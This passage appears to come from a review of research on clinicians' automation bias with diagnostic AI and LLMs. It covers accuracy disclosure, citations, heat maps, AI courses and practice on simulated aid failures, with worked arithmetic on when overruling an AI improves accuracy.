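The experiments that compare people with and without knowledge of the AI's accuracy involve students and other non-clinicians. Küper and colleagues told all of their dermatologists the AI's accuracy, and Agarwal and colleagues told all of their radiologists, so neither study has an uninformed group for comparison. In the 2026 trial by Qazi and colleagues, only one group of physicians saw ChatGPT's accuracy, but that group also saw case-by-case signals, so we can't separate the two effects.

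The figure in that trial came from standard medical tests, which measure how often the LLM answers exam-style questions correctly. A clinician can't convert such a score into the chance that a particular diagnosis is right, because real patients differ from exam questions in their diseases and in the information available about them. Half of the advice in the trial contained serious errors, so a good test score would have made the advice seem more reliable than it was.

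Another approach, selective prediction, withholds the AI's prediction when it is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) randomly assigned 125 clinicians to an AI that always gave a prediction and 134 to one that sometimes withheld it. Inaccurate predictions made clinicians' treatment decisions significantly less accurate than when they worked alone. Withholding those predictions partly restored accuracy and brought unnecessary treatment back to the level seen without AI. However, clinicians still failed to give necessary treatment more often than they did without AI. This problem appeared only among clinicians who were new to AI.

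Some of the newcomers may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the patient was well. If so, they needed to know what a missing prediction meant and how often patients without one needed treatment, neither of which they could have learned from an overall accuracy figure.

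## Why knowing the error rate does not reveal the wrong answers

A clinician who knows exactly how often an AI is wrong still has to decide whether to accept each answer. The same error rate applies to every answer, so the clinician needs evidence about the case itself to catch a mistake.

### When the clinician and the AI disagree

Suppose an AI answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a lesion is malignant, and is right 85% of the time. A clinician working alone is right 75% of the time. Their errors are independent, which means that the clinician is no more likely to be wrong on the AI's mistakes than on any other case. In 800 cases, the results would be:

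| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 510 | 90 |
| Clinician wrong | 170 | 30 |

The clinician and the AI disagree on 260 cases, and the AI is right in 170 of them (65%). A clinician who knows only the two accuracy rates therefore does best to follow the AI in every disagreement. This gives 680 correct answers but leaves all 120 of the AI's mistakes uncorrected. A clinician who overrules the AI in a random half of the disagreements corrects 45 mistakes but rejects 85 right answers, which leaves 640 correct.

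The clinician can do better by telling clear cases from unclear ones. Suppose the clinician is right 95% of the time in the clear half of the cases and 55% of the time in the unclear half, which still averages 75%, and the AI is right 85% of the time in both halves. In the clear cases, the two disagree 74 times and the clinician is right in 57. In the unclear cases, they disagree 186 times and the AI is right in 153. If the clinician overrules the AI only in the clear cases, the total rises to 720 correct answers (90%), more than either would get alone.

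The general rule uses p for the AI's accuracy and q for how often the clinician is right in cases like the one in hand. When the two disagree on a yes-or-no question and their errors are independent:

odds that the clinician is right = q/(1 − q) × (1 − p)/p

These odds favour the clinician only if q is larger than p. To overrule an AI that is right 85% of the time, a clinician should be more than 85% sure, and the confidence has to be justified. A doctor who feels 90% sure but is right in only 70% of such cases should still defer. (As with the break-even rule, the threshold is lower if accepting the AI's answer risks the more serious mistake.)

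Even this rule can fail, depending on which cases the AI gets wrong. Suppose the AI is right in all 400 of the clear cases and makes its 120 mistakes in the others. Its overall accuracy is still 85%, but every disagreement in a clear case is the clinician's mistake, and overruling the AI there lowers the number of correct answers from 680 to 660. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved a general version of this problem in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. In their setup, two agents state probabilities that are accurate on average, and a fixed rule turns the two probabilities into one yes-or-no answer. Unless the rule essentially always defers to the same agent, it does worse than the less accurate agent in some situations. Their result still allows a guarantee for one kind of teamwork, in which one agent steps in only to correct the other's "obvious" errors.

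### Mistakes that the clinician and the AI share

In the first example, disagreement between the clinician and the AI is a useful warning, because the AI is wrong in 35% of disagreements but only 6% of agreements. The warning gets weaker if the two tend to make mistakes on the same cases. The table keeps the clinician's accuracy at 75% and the AI's at 85%, and changes only how much their mistakes overlap.

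| | Independent errors | Clinician also wrong on half of the AI's mistakes | Clinician also wrong on all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI mistakes that lead to a disagreement | 90 of 120 | 60 of 120 | 0 of 120 |
| AI wrong when they disagree | 35% | 30% | 0% |
| AI wrong when they agree | 6% | 10% | 17% |

In the last column, the clinician never has a reason to suspect one of the AI's mistakes, and every disagreement is a false alarm.

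Real clinicians often fall near the middle column. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, reanalysed seven studies in which clinicians answered alone, saw an AI's advice and answered again. In one, 21 endoscopists judged video clips of bowel growths with a real AI tool. In the published counts, their first answer was wrong in 48% of the readings where the AI was wrong and 14% of those where it was right. They shared 1,371 of the AI's 2,865 mistakes, compared with about 660 if the errors had been independent. After seeing the advice, they still gave the wrong answer in 82% of those 1,371 readings.

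How much clinicians' errors overlap with the AI's varies widely between tasks. Clinicians reading heart tracings were wrong in 67% of cases when the AI was wrong and 29% when it was right. For orthopaedic surgeons looking for spinal fractures on X-rays, the figures were almost the same (22% and 21%), though the 22% comes from only 64 readings. The heart-tracing study used simulated AI advice, so its overlap partly reflects which cases the researchers chose to give wrong advice on.

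Clinicians and AI can be expected to make some of the same errors. A blurred image or an unusual form of a disease is hard for both, and developers often train AI on doctors' diagnoses, including their mistakes. With an LLM, the clinician can also pass on an error directly. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) describes how the information a clinician gives the AI can make its advice better or worse. A doctor who mentions a mistaken suspicion and gets it back as a recommendation may take this as confirmation. A hospital that asks for a second opinion only when the clinician and the AI disagree will miss these shared errors.

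### Estimating the error rate and acting on it

People can know roughly how often an AI fails and still follow its wrong advice. In the first experiment by Vicente and Matute, students classified tissue samples with a sham AI that was wrong 16.7% of the time, and at the end they estimated how often it had been wrong.

| What students had read about the AI | Average estimate of its error rate | Wrong advice followed |
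|---|---|---|
| 20% wrong | 27.3% | 13% |
| 80% correct | 35.0% | 20% |
| No figure | 22.3% | 29% |

The students who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy estimated it best but followed the most wrong advice. Both other groups underestimated it. Because students gave their estimates after the task, we can't tell whether a low opinion of the AI made them more careful or whether rejecting more of its answers lowered their opinion of it. Either way, an accurate estimate was not enough to protect students from wrong advice. All of the AI's errors were on a single type of sample, so a student who noticed this would have known which answers to doubt without knowing the error rate.

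Clinicians can also have doubts about a wrong answer and accept it anyway. The pilot study *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* tested this with 59 nurses and nine physicians. Each read 21 short cases with an LLM's diagnosis and recommendation, which were deliberately wrong in 11 cases. For each case, they decided whether to accept the recommendation and rated their trust in it from 1 to 7. They then learned whether it had been right, and gained or lost points accordingly.

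Trust was 0.77 points lower for wrong recommendations than for right ones, but this is an average, so it doesn't show that the people who accepted a wrong recommendation had noticed anything odd about it. Participants accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of the 680 right ones (16%). These figures count 50 responses that ran out of time as rejections, but leaving them out changes little. Participants had ample information about the AI's error rate, because they were told after every case whether it was right. By the end, they had seen it fail more often than it succeeded.

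When these participants rejected a recommendation, they were right 77% of the time, but that figure depends on the AI being wrong in more than half of the cases. If they had rejected the same shares of right and wrong advice from an AI that was 85% accurate, only 35% of their rejections would have been correct. With a 95% accurate AI, the share would have been 14%.

The radiologists in the study by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues worked with a sham AI that was right 73% of the time. When their BI-RADS category differed from the AI's, they were wrong in 70% of cases, compared with 36% of all their decisions. The published rates imply that they departed from a right suggestion about twice as often as they corrected a wrong one. The 70% figure shows that disagreeing with the AI is a poor sign of having caught an error, but it doesn't prove that the radiologists would have done better by agreeing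 more. Some of the disagreements were not deliberate, because the radiologists had not opened the AI's suggestion for 16% of the mammograms, and difficult images probably produced both more disagreements and more mistakes.

Time spent on a case is no better as a sign that the AI is wrong. The radiologists took an average of 89 seconds when they corrected a wrong suggestion, compared with 79 seconds overall. But they took longer, 95 seconds, when they replaced a correct suggestion with a category that was too high.

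### Cues attached to a single answer

Some products show information about each answer, such as a citation, a heat map or a confidence score. Unlike an overall error rate, this information can help a clinician pick out the wrong answers, but only if it looks different when the AI is wrong.

Chanda and colleagues measured how well citations reveal an LLM's wrong answers. Three physicians rated the citations for 192 questions. For 154 of these, the LLM gave at least one citation that most of the physicians judged supportive. It answered 93% of those 154 correctly, compared with 66% of the other 38. Answers without a supportive citation were therefore more likely to be wrong, but checking only those would have missed 11 of the LLM's 24 errors.

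The table shows what the 46 physicians in the study did when they disagreed with the LLM and either the physician or the LLM was right. The rows are based on each physician's own judgement of the citations.

| Citations, in the physician's view | Adopted the LLM's right answer (RAIR) | Kept their own right answer (RSR) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
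| None supported the answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians accepted every kind of advice, right and wrong, more often when it appeared to be supported. Their signal-detection criterion (c), which is lower when people are more willing to accept advice, fell from 0.9 without apparent support to −0.6 with it. Their ability to tell right advice from wrong (d′) did not improve. It was 1.0 without support and 0.3 with it, though both figures are imprecise. Only an experiment that attached good and bad citations at random could show whether the citations changed the physicians' minds.

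The physicians also overreacted to missing support. The LLM was right in 50 of the 75 disagreements where they saw no support. They ended up with the right answer in 40, ten fewer than if they had always accepted the LLM's answer. Across the whole study, the physicians answered 82.6% of questions correctly with the LLM's help, but would have reached about 87.5% by copying it every time. The questions came from public exam collections that may have been in the LLM's training data, so the gap could be smaller with real patients.

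Citations can persuade without adding much evidence because they aren't independent of the answer. The LLM in this study wrote its answer from the passages it cited. A passage that concerned the right disease but didn't settle the question could mislead both the LLM and the physician who read it to check the answer. Chanda and colleagues cite earlier research in which even randomly chosen citations increased people's trust in an LLM's answers. A clinician who looks the question up in a separate guideline gets better evidence, because the guideline's content doesn't depend on the LLM's answer.

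Heat maps can lead to the same double counting that Agarwal and colleagues found with AI predictions. A heat map that highlights a shadow the radiologist has already noticed adds little information, but the radiologist may treat it as fresh evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows in a mathematical model that the loss from double counting can exceed the value of what the AI adds, in which case informative advice makes decisions worse.

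The most encouraging result for cues comes from the experiment in Milan by Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, in which the researchers had altered some of the AI's categories. AuntMinnieEurope gives the results for two ways of working:

| | Followed the altered category, without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
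| AI's category shown before the radiologist's own reading | 65 of 180 (36%) | 32 of 180 (18%) |
| AI's category shown after it | 61 of 180 (34%) | 31 of 180 (17%) |

The least experienced readers had the largest drop when they saw the AI's category first, from 42% to 20%. On mammograms where the category was unaltered, accuracy was 90.1% with the AI and heat maps and 86.2% without AI, so the radiologists don't seem to have become sceptical of all the AI's categories. Reading the mammogram before seeing the AI's category made hardly any difference. The size of the benefit is uncertain because there were only six readers and the heat maps were always in the last session.

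The heat maps may also have worked better than they would on real AI errors. The researchers produced them with Grad-CAM, which calculates which parts of an image most influenced an AI's output, but the false category they displayed did not come from the AI. If they left the heat map unchanged, it still reflected the AI's original analysis and could contradict the false category. When an AI really misreads a mammogram, the category and the heat map come from the same misreading, so the map may make the mistake look well founded.

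Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found no significant effect from heat maps that a senior radiologist had drawn by hand, but their groups may have been too small to show a benefit. In a larger experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased AI advice either.

Another option is to show more than one possible answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), which was not specific to medicine, tested this on 122 questions for which the AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's two leading answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions where the AI was right, but by only a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. The low confidence was informative, since the AI got 76 of the 122 questions wrong. A confidence score helps if it is low mainly when the AI is wrong, but it only makes errors more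 convincing if the AI is just as confident in them.

### When the AI is more accurate than its user

Campagner and colleagues proved a simple condition for a clinician to improve on a more accurate AI. Assuming that clinicians keep any answer on which they and the AI agree, correct overrides have to outnumber wrong ones. An override here means that the clinician keeps an answer that the AI disagrees with. The seven studies show how hard this is:

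| Task | AI alone | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with AI | Correct overrides | Wrong overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart tracings | 70% | 59% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Bleeding risk on endoscopy | 83% | 73% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Knee MRI | 80% | 76% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 81% | 78% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Spinal X-rays | 78% | 79% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 80% | 83% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
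| Bowel growths | 73% | 77% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

In the first four studies, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and the clinicians with AI did worse than the AI alone. They seem to have fallen short mainly because they overruled the AI too often. When they had been wrong and the AI was right, they adopted its answer in at most 41% of cases. Campagner and colleagues call the shortfall a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but the clinicians kept at least 84% of their right answers when the AI was wrong. A warning that made them more sceptical would probably have lowered their accuracy further.

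Other studies show the same pattern. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which people with AI did better than people alone. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians with GPT-4, an LLM from 2023, scored higher on patient-care tasks than those without it, but did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

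Newer systems can outperform their users by a much wider margin. On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, which simulates a panel of doctors who ask questions, order tests and debate the diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system was right on 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians who could use textbooks and internet searches. On emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. The Korean news site iNews24 notes that the physicians were generalists, whereas specialists or teams would handle such difficult cases in a hospital. The physicians worked without the system, so the study doesn't show how often they would have accepted its mistakes. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that a simulation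 can't establish what would happen to patients.

If errors are independent, the results for the very hard cases are far more lopsided than in the opening example. Out of 100 cases, only the system would be right on about 53, and only the physician on about six. When exactly one of them was right, it would be the system 90% of the time. Even a physician who never gave up a correct answer could catch only about six of the system's 17 mistakes, and fewer if the two tended to err on the same cases.

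A clinician can still have information that the AI lacks. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that accurately predicts whether someone will go to the cinema. Anyone who learns that the person has just broken a leg should ignore the prediction. In a clinic, the equivalent might be a scan filed under the wrong patient's name, or a symptom that nobody entered into the system. These are good reasons to overrule even a very accurate AI, because its accuracy was measured on cases without that problem. A general feeling that this patient is different is a weaker reason, since clinicians may have that feeling just as often when the AI is right.

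## General AI courses for clinicians

A general AI course teaches clinicians how AI models work, how to question them and how to judge their answers. In the most direct test so far, physicians who had completed a 20-hour course still reasoned less accurately when the AI's advice contained errors. They might have done worse without the course, but no published trial appears to have tested this by randomly assigning clinicians to a course or no course and then giving both groups wrong advice.

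### What the courses cover

Tzortzatou Nanopoulou (2026) writes in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* that clinicians should be able to interpret figures such as sensitivity and positive predictive value, compare a vendor's claims with published research, and check whether a product works equally well for different groups of patients. They should also notice when an AI invents facts, or when a hospital uses it on patients who differ from those in its training data.

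Most of these skills help a hospital choose or monitor a product. Spotting invented facts is more useful for judging a single answer, because a clinician can compare the answer with the patient's record.

*Implementation of AI in oncology*, a systematic review, found that most projects gave users little or no formal training. One showed trainee surgeons a one-minute video about AI before they used it. The physicians in the trials below therefore had far more training than most clinicians get.

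### Trained physicians and planted errors

Before their 2026 trial of accuracy figures and traffic lights, Qazi's group tested whether wrong advice misleads physicians who have taken an AI course. They ran the trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025 and published it in *NEJM AI*. According to the preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, all 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them, and how to evaluate their output critically. The trial's entry rules, reproduced in *Measuring automation bias in doctors using AI for diagnosis*, required at least ten hours of training with hands-on practice.

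Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use their normal reference sources and, if they wished, read a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive unaltered recommendations and the other 22 to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of these errors. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that got worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease in which the immune system disrupts the signals from nerves to muscles. The altered advice suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. As support, it cited an electromyogram, a test of electrical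 activity in the muscles, that was not in the information given to the physicians. A course on evaluating AI output should help people catch this kind of mistake. A physician could have found it by looking for the test result in the case.

Reviewers scored each answer without knowing which group the physician was in. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), sets out the scoring scheme. Physicians named three possible diagnoses and earned points for each plausible one, for the evidence they gave for and against it, and for up to three sensible next steps. They also chose the most likely diagnosis, which earned two points if it was the best answer and one if it was reasonable.

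| Average score over all six cases | Error-free advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Most likely diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The differences in the last column are larger than the gaps between the averages (11.6 and 14.4 points) because the researchers adjusted them statistically. The group that received flawed advice did considerably worse with or without the adjustment.

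These averages probably understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation, because half of that group's cases came with sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those cases, the loss on the three cases with flawed advice would average about 28 points. Some physicians also never saw the errors, since NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the rest were unaffected, the loss on flawed cases among those who consulted ChatGPT would be about 40 points. Both estimates would be too high if noticing some errors led physicians to distrust the sound advice too, because part of the loss would then have come from the sound cases.

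The physicians were free to ignore the advice and had other sources to check it against, but they still deferred to it often enough to lower their scores substantially. A hospital therefore can't assume that a course of this length will protect clinicians from the AI's mistakes, even if they are free to ignore its advice.

### What the trial can't show

The trial had no untrained group, so it doesn't measure the course's effect. Untrained physicians might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 30, in which case the course would have prevented more than half of the harm.

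Bihorac describes a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which 457 US clinicians assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy was 11.3 points lower with systematically biased AI predictions than without AI. The loss in Pakistan was larger, but that doesn't mean the course was useless, because the two studies used different tasks and scoring and measured the loss from different baselines.

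Jabbour and colleagues compared wrong advice with no advice, whereas Qazi's group compared flawed advice with error-free advice. Physicians in the error-free group could copy a good list of diagnoses and tests from ChatGPT. Physicians who received a flawed recommendation didn't have that help, so they would have scored lower even if they had recognised the error and ignored it. The 14 points therefore combine harm from wrong advice with the absence of useful advice, and the trial can't separate the two.

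Wrong advice can be worse than no advice, at least for inexperienced people. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomly assigned 111 novice medical students to see correct AI explanations, misleading ones or none. Misleading explanations made the students' diagnoses significantly less accurate than no explanation did, while correct ones did not significantly improve accuracy. The students were not reliably more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

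### Trained physicians with and without an LLM

Another trial by the same group included a comparison without AI but no planted errors. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports on 60 physicians in Pakistan, recruited between December 2024 and May 2025. The researchers trained them, then randomly assigned them to work with or without GPT-4o. Both groups could use conventional resources and had 75 minutes for up to six cases.

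Among the 58 physicians who finished, those with GPT-4o averaged 71.4% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 42.6% for those without it (adjusted difference 27.5 points, 95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about ten minutes per case. GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it.

*Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025) registered the same scoring scheme that the group later used in the trial with planted errors. Physicians with flawed advice in the later trial scored 73.3%, far above the 42.6% for physicians with no AI in the earlier one, but the 42.6% is not a safe estimate of how the later physicians would have done alone. Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% in the later trial, compared with 71.4% for those who used GPT-4o in the earlier one. The later cases may have been easier, and the ready-made recommendations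 those physicians received may be more useful than what physicians get by writing their own requests.

The gap between GPT-4o and its users suggests that the trained physicians failed to use some of its good advice. Part of the gap may reflect thoroughness, because the scoring rewarded complete lists of evidence and next steps, which an LLM can write faster than a physician with limited time. But the physicians outscored GPT-4o in 31% of cases, according to LUMS, the Lahore university where Qazi works. Qazi said that these cases involved warning signs and details of the patient's situation that the AI seemed to have missed. Scores vary from case to case, though, so the physicians would have come out ahead in some cases by chance.

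The large benefit of GPT-4o contrasts with the result of an earlier US trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), in which access to an LLM did not significantly improve the diagnostic reasoning of 50 physicians. The physicians in Pakistan had learned how to use an LLM and the Americans had not, which may explain the difference. But the trials also differed in country, participants and AI model, so we can't tell whether the course caused it.

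### Better scores and more confidence after a short course

A much shorter course also preceded a large improvement, though again we can't tell how much of the improvement the training caused. In *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners*, Qunaibi, Al-Qaaneh and colleagues (2026) gave 326 physicians from 39 countries a 1.5-hour online course. It covered ethics, privacy and the uses of AI in diagnosis and treatment, and included instructions to examine the AI's answers and reasoning carefully before accepting them.

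The 326 physicians took a multiple-choice test before the course and a similar one afterwards. Their average score rose from 56.9% to 77.6%, and the share who reached the 80% pass mark rose from 6.4% to 58.6%. But they could use ChatGPT in the second test and not in the first, and an LLM that is good at exam questions could have produced the whole improvement without any course. They were also a fifth of the 1,665 eligible physicians who had signed up, and were probably more motivated than the rest.

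After the course, the physicians had more confidence in the AI's accuracy and were more willing to use it with patients. This could help people who had underrated it, as the dermatologists in the study by Küper and colleagues seem to have done, but it could also make clinicians accept more wrong advice. We can't tell from the test which happened, because the researchers did not separate the questions that ChatGPT got right from those it got wrong. A hospital that offers a course mainly to protect against over-reliance should check that it doesn't just make staff more enthusiastic about AI.

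### A lecture followed by a chatbot exercise

Some medical schools are starting this training before students reach the wards. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot exercise with 185 second-year medical students. The students attended a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then worked through a case in a web application. They ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted a built-in chatbot and ranked them again. They also rated how much the AI had influenced them.

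Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for 94. The students who had done worst on their own gained the most, although some of them would probably have improved on a second attempt anyway.

Students whose answers got worse and those whose answers improved both rated the chatbot as more influential than did students whose accuracy didn't change. The students could tell that the chatbot had changed their minds but did not seem to know whether the change was for the better. Hayden and colleagues consider this consistent with automation bias.

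The 26 students who ended up with worse answers had all just attended a lecture on AI's limitations, so the lecture did not protect everyone. It may have protected some students, but the study had no comparison group that skipped the lecture. The exercise used only one case, and another might have given the chatbot more or fewer chances to mislead students. Hayden and colleagues recommend combining coursework with AI practice and a teacher-led discussion, which would let students learn where the AI had misled them.

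### Tutorials for laypeople

An older experiment included an untrained group, but its participants were laypeople. In 2022, Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin randomly assigned people to receive a tutorial or none before they made decisions with a machine-learning model. The tutorials differed in whether they were interactive and whether they covered the specific model that people would use.

An interactive tutorial about that particular model reduced over-reliance among people who were good at the task. People who were poor at the task relied on the model about as much as before, whichever tutorial they received. This may be because a tutorial can prompt people to question an answer but can't give them the knowledge to find a better one. Clinicians may benefit most in their own specialty, and a junior doctor who can't yet diagnose a condition alone may benefit little. However, the experiment predates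 ChatGPT, and models that make simple predictions don't generate fluent justifications for their mistakes as an LLM can.

### Is wrong advice from AI worse than wrong advice from a colleague?

Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu object to treating the harm from planted errors as a special weakness in how physicians use AI. They argue that wrong information from a colleague also harms a physician's reasoning, so the aim should be calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the advice is.

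Good evidence supports the first part of their argument. In Gaube and colleagues' experiment, wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty adopted recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed the source was an AI or a human specialist. Qazi's group could have tested the objection directly by giving a third set of physicians the same errors under a colleague's name. Because it didn't, we don't know whether the 14-point loss has anything to do with AI in particular.

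In their 2026 article in *BMJ Quality & Safety*, summarised in *Human AI dyads need new evaluation models*, Rodman and Zwaan also suggest a different standard for judging AI, namely whether a clinician and an AI together reason better than the clinician alone. The trial with planted errors can't test this either, because everyone in it had access to AI advice.

Even so, the objection doesn't make the course a better safeguard. A patient with myasthenia gravis who is misdiagnosed with ALS is no better off because a colleague could have made the same mistake. AI errors can also spread more widely, since one product may repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it. A colleague may also be easier to question. Bihorac describes asking a resident who proposes ALS which finding suggested it and how they explain the drooping eyelids. A physician can ask an LLM the same questions, but it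 may produce more invented evidence for a wrong diagnosis.

The objection matters more for what a course should aim for. A course that only made physicians reject AI advice would have removed much of the benefit that trained physicians gained from GPT-4o. Calibrated trust is a better aim, as long as physicians apply it to individual answers and not only to the AI as a whole.

Qazi and colleagues seem to have reached a similar view. In their 2026 trial, they tried to get physicians to scrutinize an LLM's recommendations according to how accurate they were. Accuracy figures and traffic lights raised the scores of physicians who already had AI training, so the training had evidently left room for improvement.

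### The trial that is still missing

Qunaibi and colleagues decided against an untrained group because the course was the main incentive to take part, and they expected people without it to lose interest. A waiting list would solve much of this problem. Everyone would get the course, but a randomly chosen half would take it only after the test. Both halves would use the AI during the test.

Suppose that in such a trial, planted errors lower untrained physicians' scores by 14 points and the course halves this loss. Researchers could divide physicians into four groups, trained or untrained, with or without errors in the advice, and compare the loss from errors between trained and untrained physicians. If each score were as precise as in the trial by Qazi's group, about 60 physicians per group, or 240 in total, would give an 80% chance of detecting the seven-point difference. The new trial would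 need more physicians if the confidence intervals in Qazi's trial did not fully account for each physician answering several cases. But Qunaibi and colleagues had 326 physicians complete a course and two tests, so a trial of roughly this size is feasible.

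## Letting clinicians practise on AI mistakes

Failure exposure gives clinicians some wrong AI suggestions during training and then shows them which ones misled them. In experiments with a simulated control system, people who had met such mistakes in training checked later advice more thoroughly, and in one experiment fewer of them followed a wrong diagnosis. The protection seems to apply mainly to the kind of mistake people have practised on, and no published trial appears to have tested the method on clinicians.

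### Why experience might work better than a warning

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, describe over-reliance as a habit that reinforces itself. When an aid keeps giving correct advice, people trust it more and check it less. If nothing goes wrong, they check even less the next time. A failure interrupts this cycle and affects trust much more than a success does. The students in their experiment needed about 20 correct diagnoses from the aid to regain the trust they lost after a single wrong one.

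Clinicians rarely get this corrective experience, because diagnostic AI is usually right and a doctor who accepts a wrong all-clear may not learn of the mistake for months, if ever. In training, an instructor can include AI mistakes and reveal them within minutes, without harming patients.

### Practising on a simulated spacecraft

Most of the evidence comes from AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life support system. Participants have to find and repair faults such as leaks and blocked valves. An automated aid raises an alarm when it detects a fault, names the cause and recommends a repair. Participants can check the diagnosis by clicking to see tank levels, gas flows and graphs.

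Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people on this task. Some saw the aid make a few wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that it might fail. In the test, those who had seen wrong diagnoses checked the aid's advice significantly more thoroughly. When the aid then gave a wrong diagnosis, about five participants (a fifth) followed it, too few to show whether seeing errors in training had made people less likely to do so.

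In the same year, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested the effect of practising on faults that the aid missed. They warned all the engineering students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check the system. One group then trained with an aid that made no mistakes. For the other group, the aid missed two of the ten faults, and the experimenter told the students afterwards how many faults they had caught.

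The first time the aid missed a fault in the test, 8 of the 10 students who had only been warned missed it too, compared with 2 of the 11 who had practised on faults it had missed. The study is tiny, but it directly compares a general warning with practice on the aid's failures, and the difference is very large. By the next fault the aid missed, the warned students had caught up (2 of 9 missed it), presumably because they had now experienced a failure themselves.

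The practice did not protect students against a different kind of mistake. At the end of the test, the aid detected a fault but gave the wrong cause, and 17 of the 23 students followed it, in almost equal proportions in the two groups. Both groups had also opened only about 60% of the readings they needed to check earlier diagnoses. Practice on wrong diagnoses seems to have a similarly narrow effect, since participants who had it checked later diagnoses more carefully but did not monitor the system more closely when the aid was silent.

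Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell (2016) left a longer gap, of a week, between training and test. They trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a simulated control system. The automation worked perfectly for one group, missed faults for another, and detected faults but misdiagnosed them for a third. In the test, everyone spent three hours with automation that made both kinds of mistake. People who had practised on missed faults were very prone to follow a wrong diagnosis. The three types of training also produced different levels of trust, but these differences disappeared during the test.

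For clinicians, missed faults correspond to errors of omission, and wrong diagnoses correspond to errors of commission. If the results carry over, radiologists who practise on tumours that CAD software failed to mark may get better at searching unmarked areas but not at rejecting an LLM's wrong diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of every function the automation performs.

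### Checking the advice and catching the mistake

The best evidence that experiencing a failure changes people's decisions comes from an experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues with 88 engineering students. All of them knew that the aid was imperfect and had been told to check every diagnosis. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis of the session was wrong. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. The table shows how many students followed that final wrong diagnosis.

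| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Students with no earlier mistake | Students with one earlier mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

The overall difference is only just statistically significant, with a p-value of about 0.02 on the researchers' test and 0.049 on Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts better. Almost all of the difference comes from the students who saw five correct diagnoses in between. Among those who saw 20, the numbers were three and two, so the experiment can't show that the protection lasts.

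The effect on checking seemed to last. Among the students who saw 20 correct diagnoses, those with an early failure opened 97% of the readings needed to verify the aid's advice, compared with 92% for the others. This gap did not shrink significantly over two hours, and the extra checks did not take them significantly longer.

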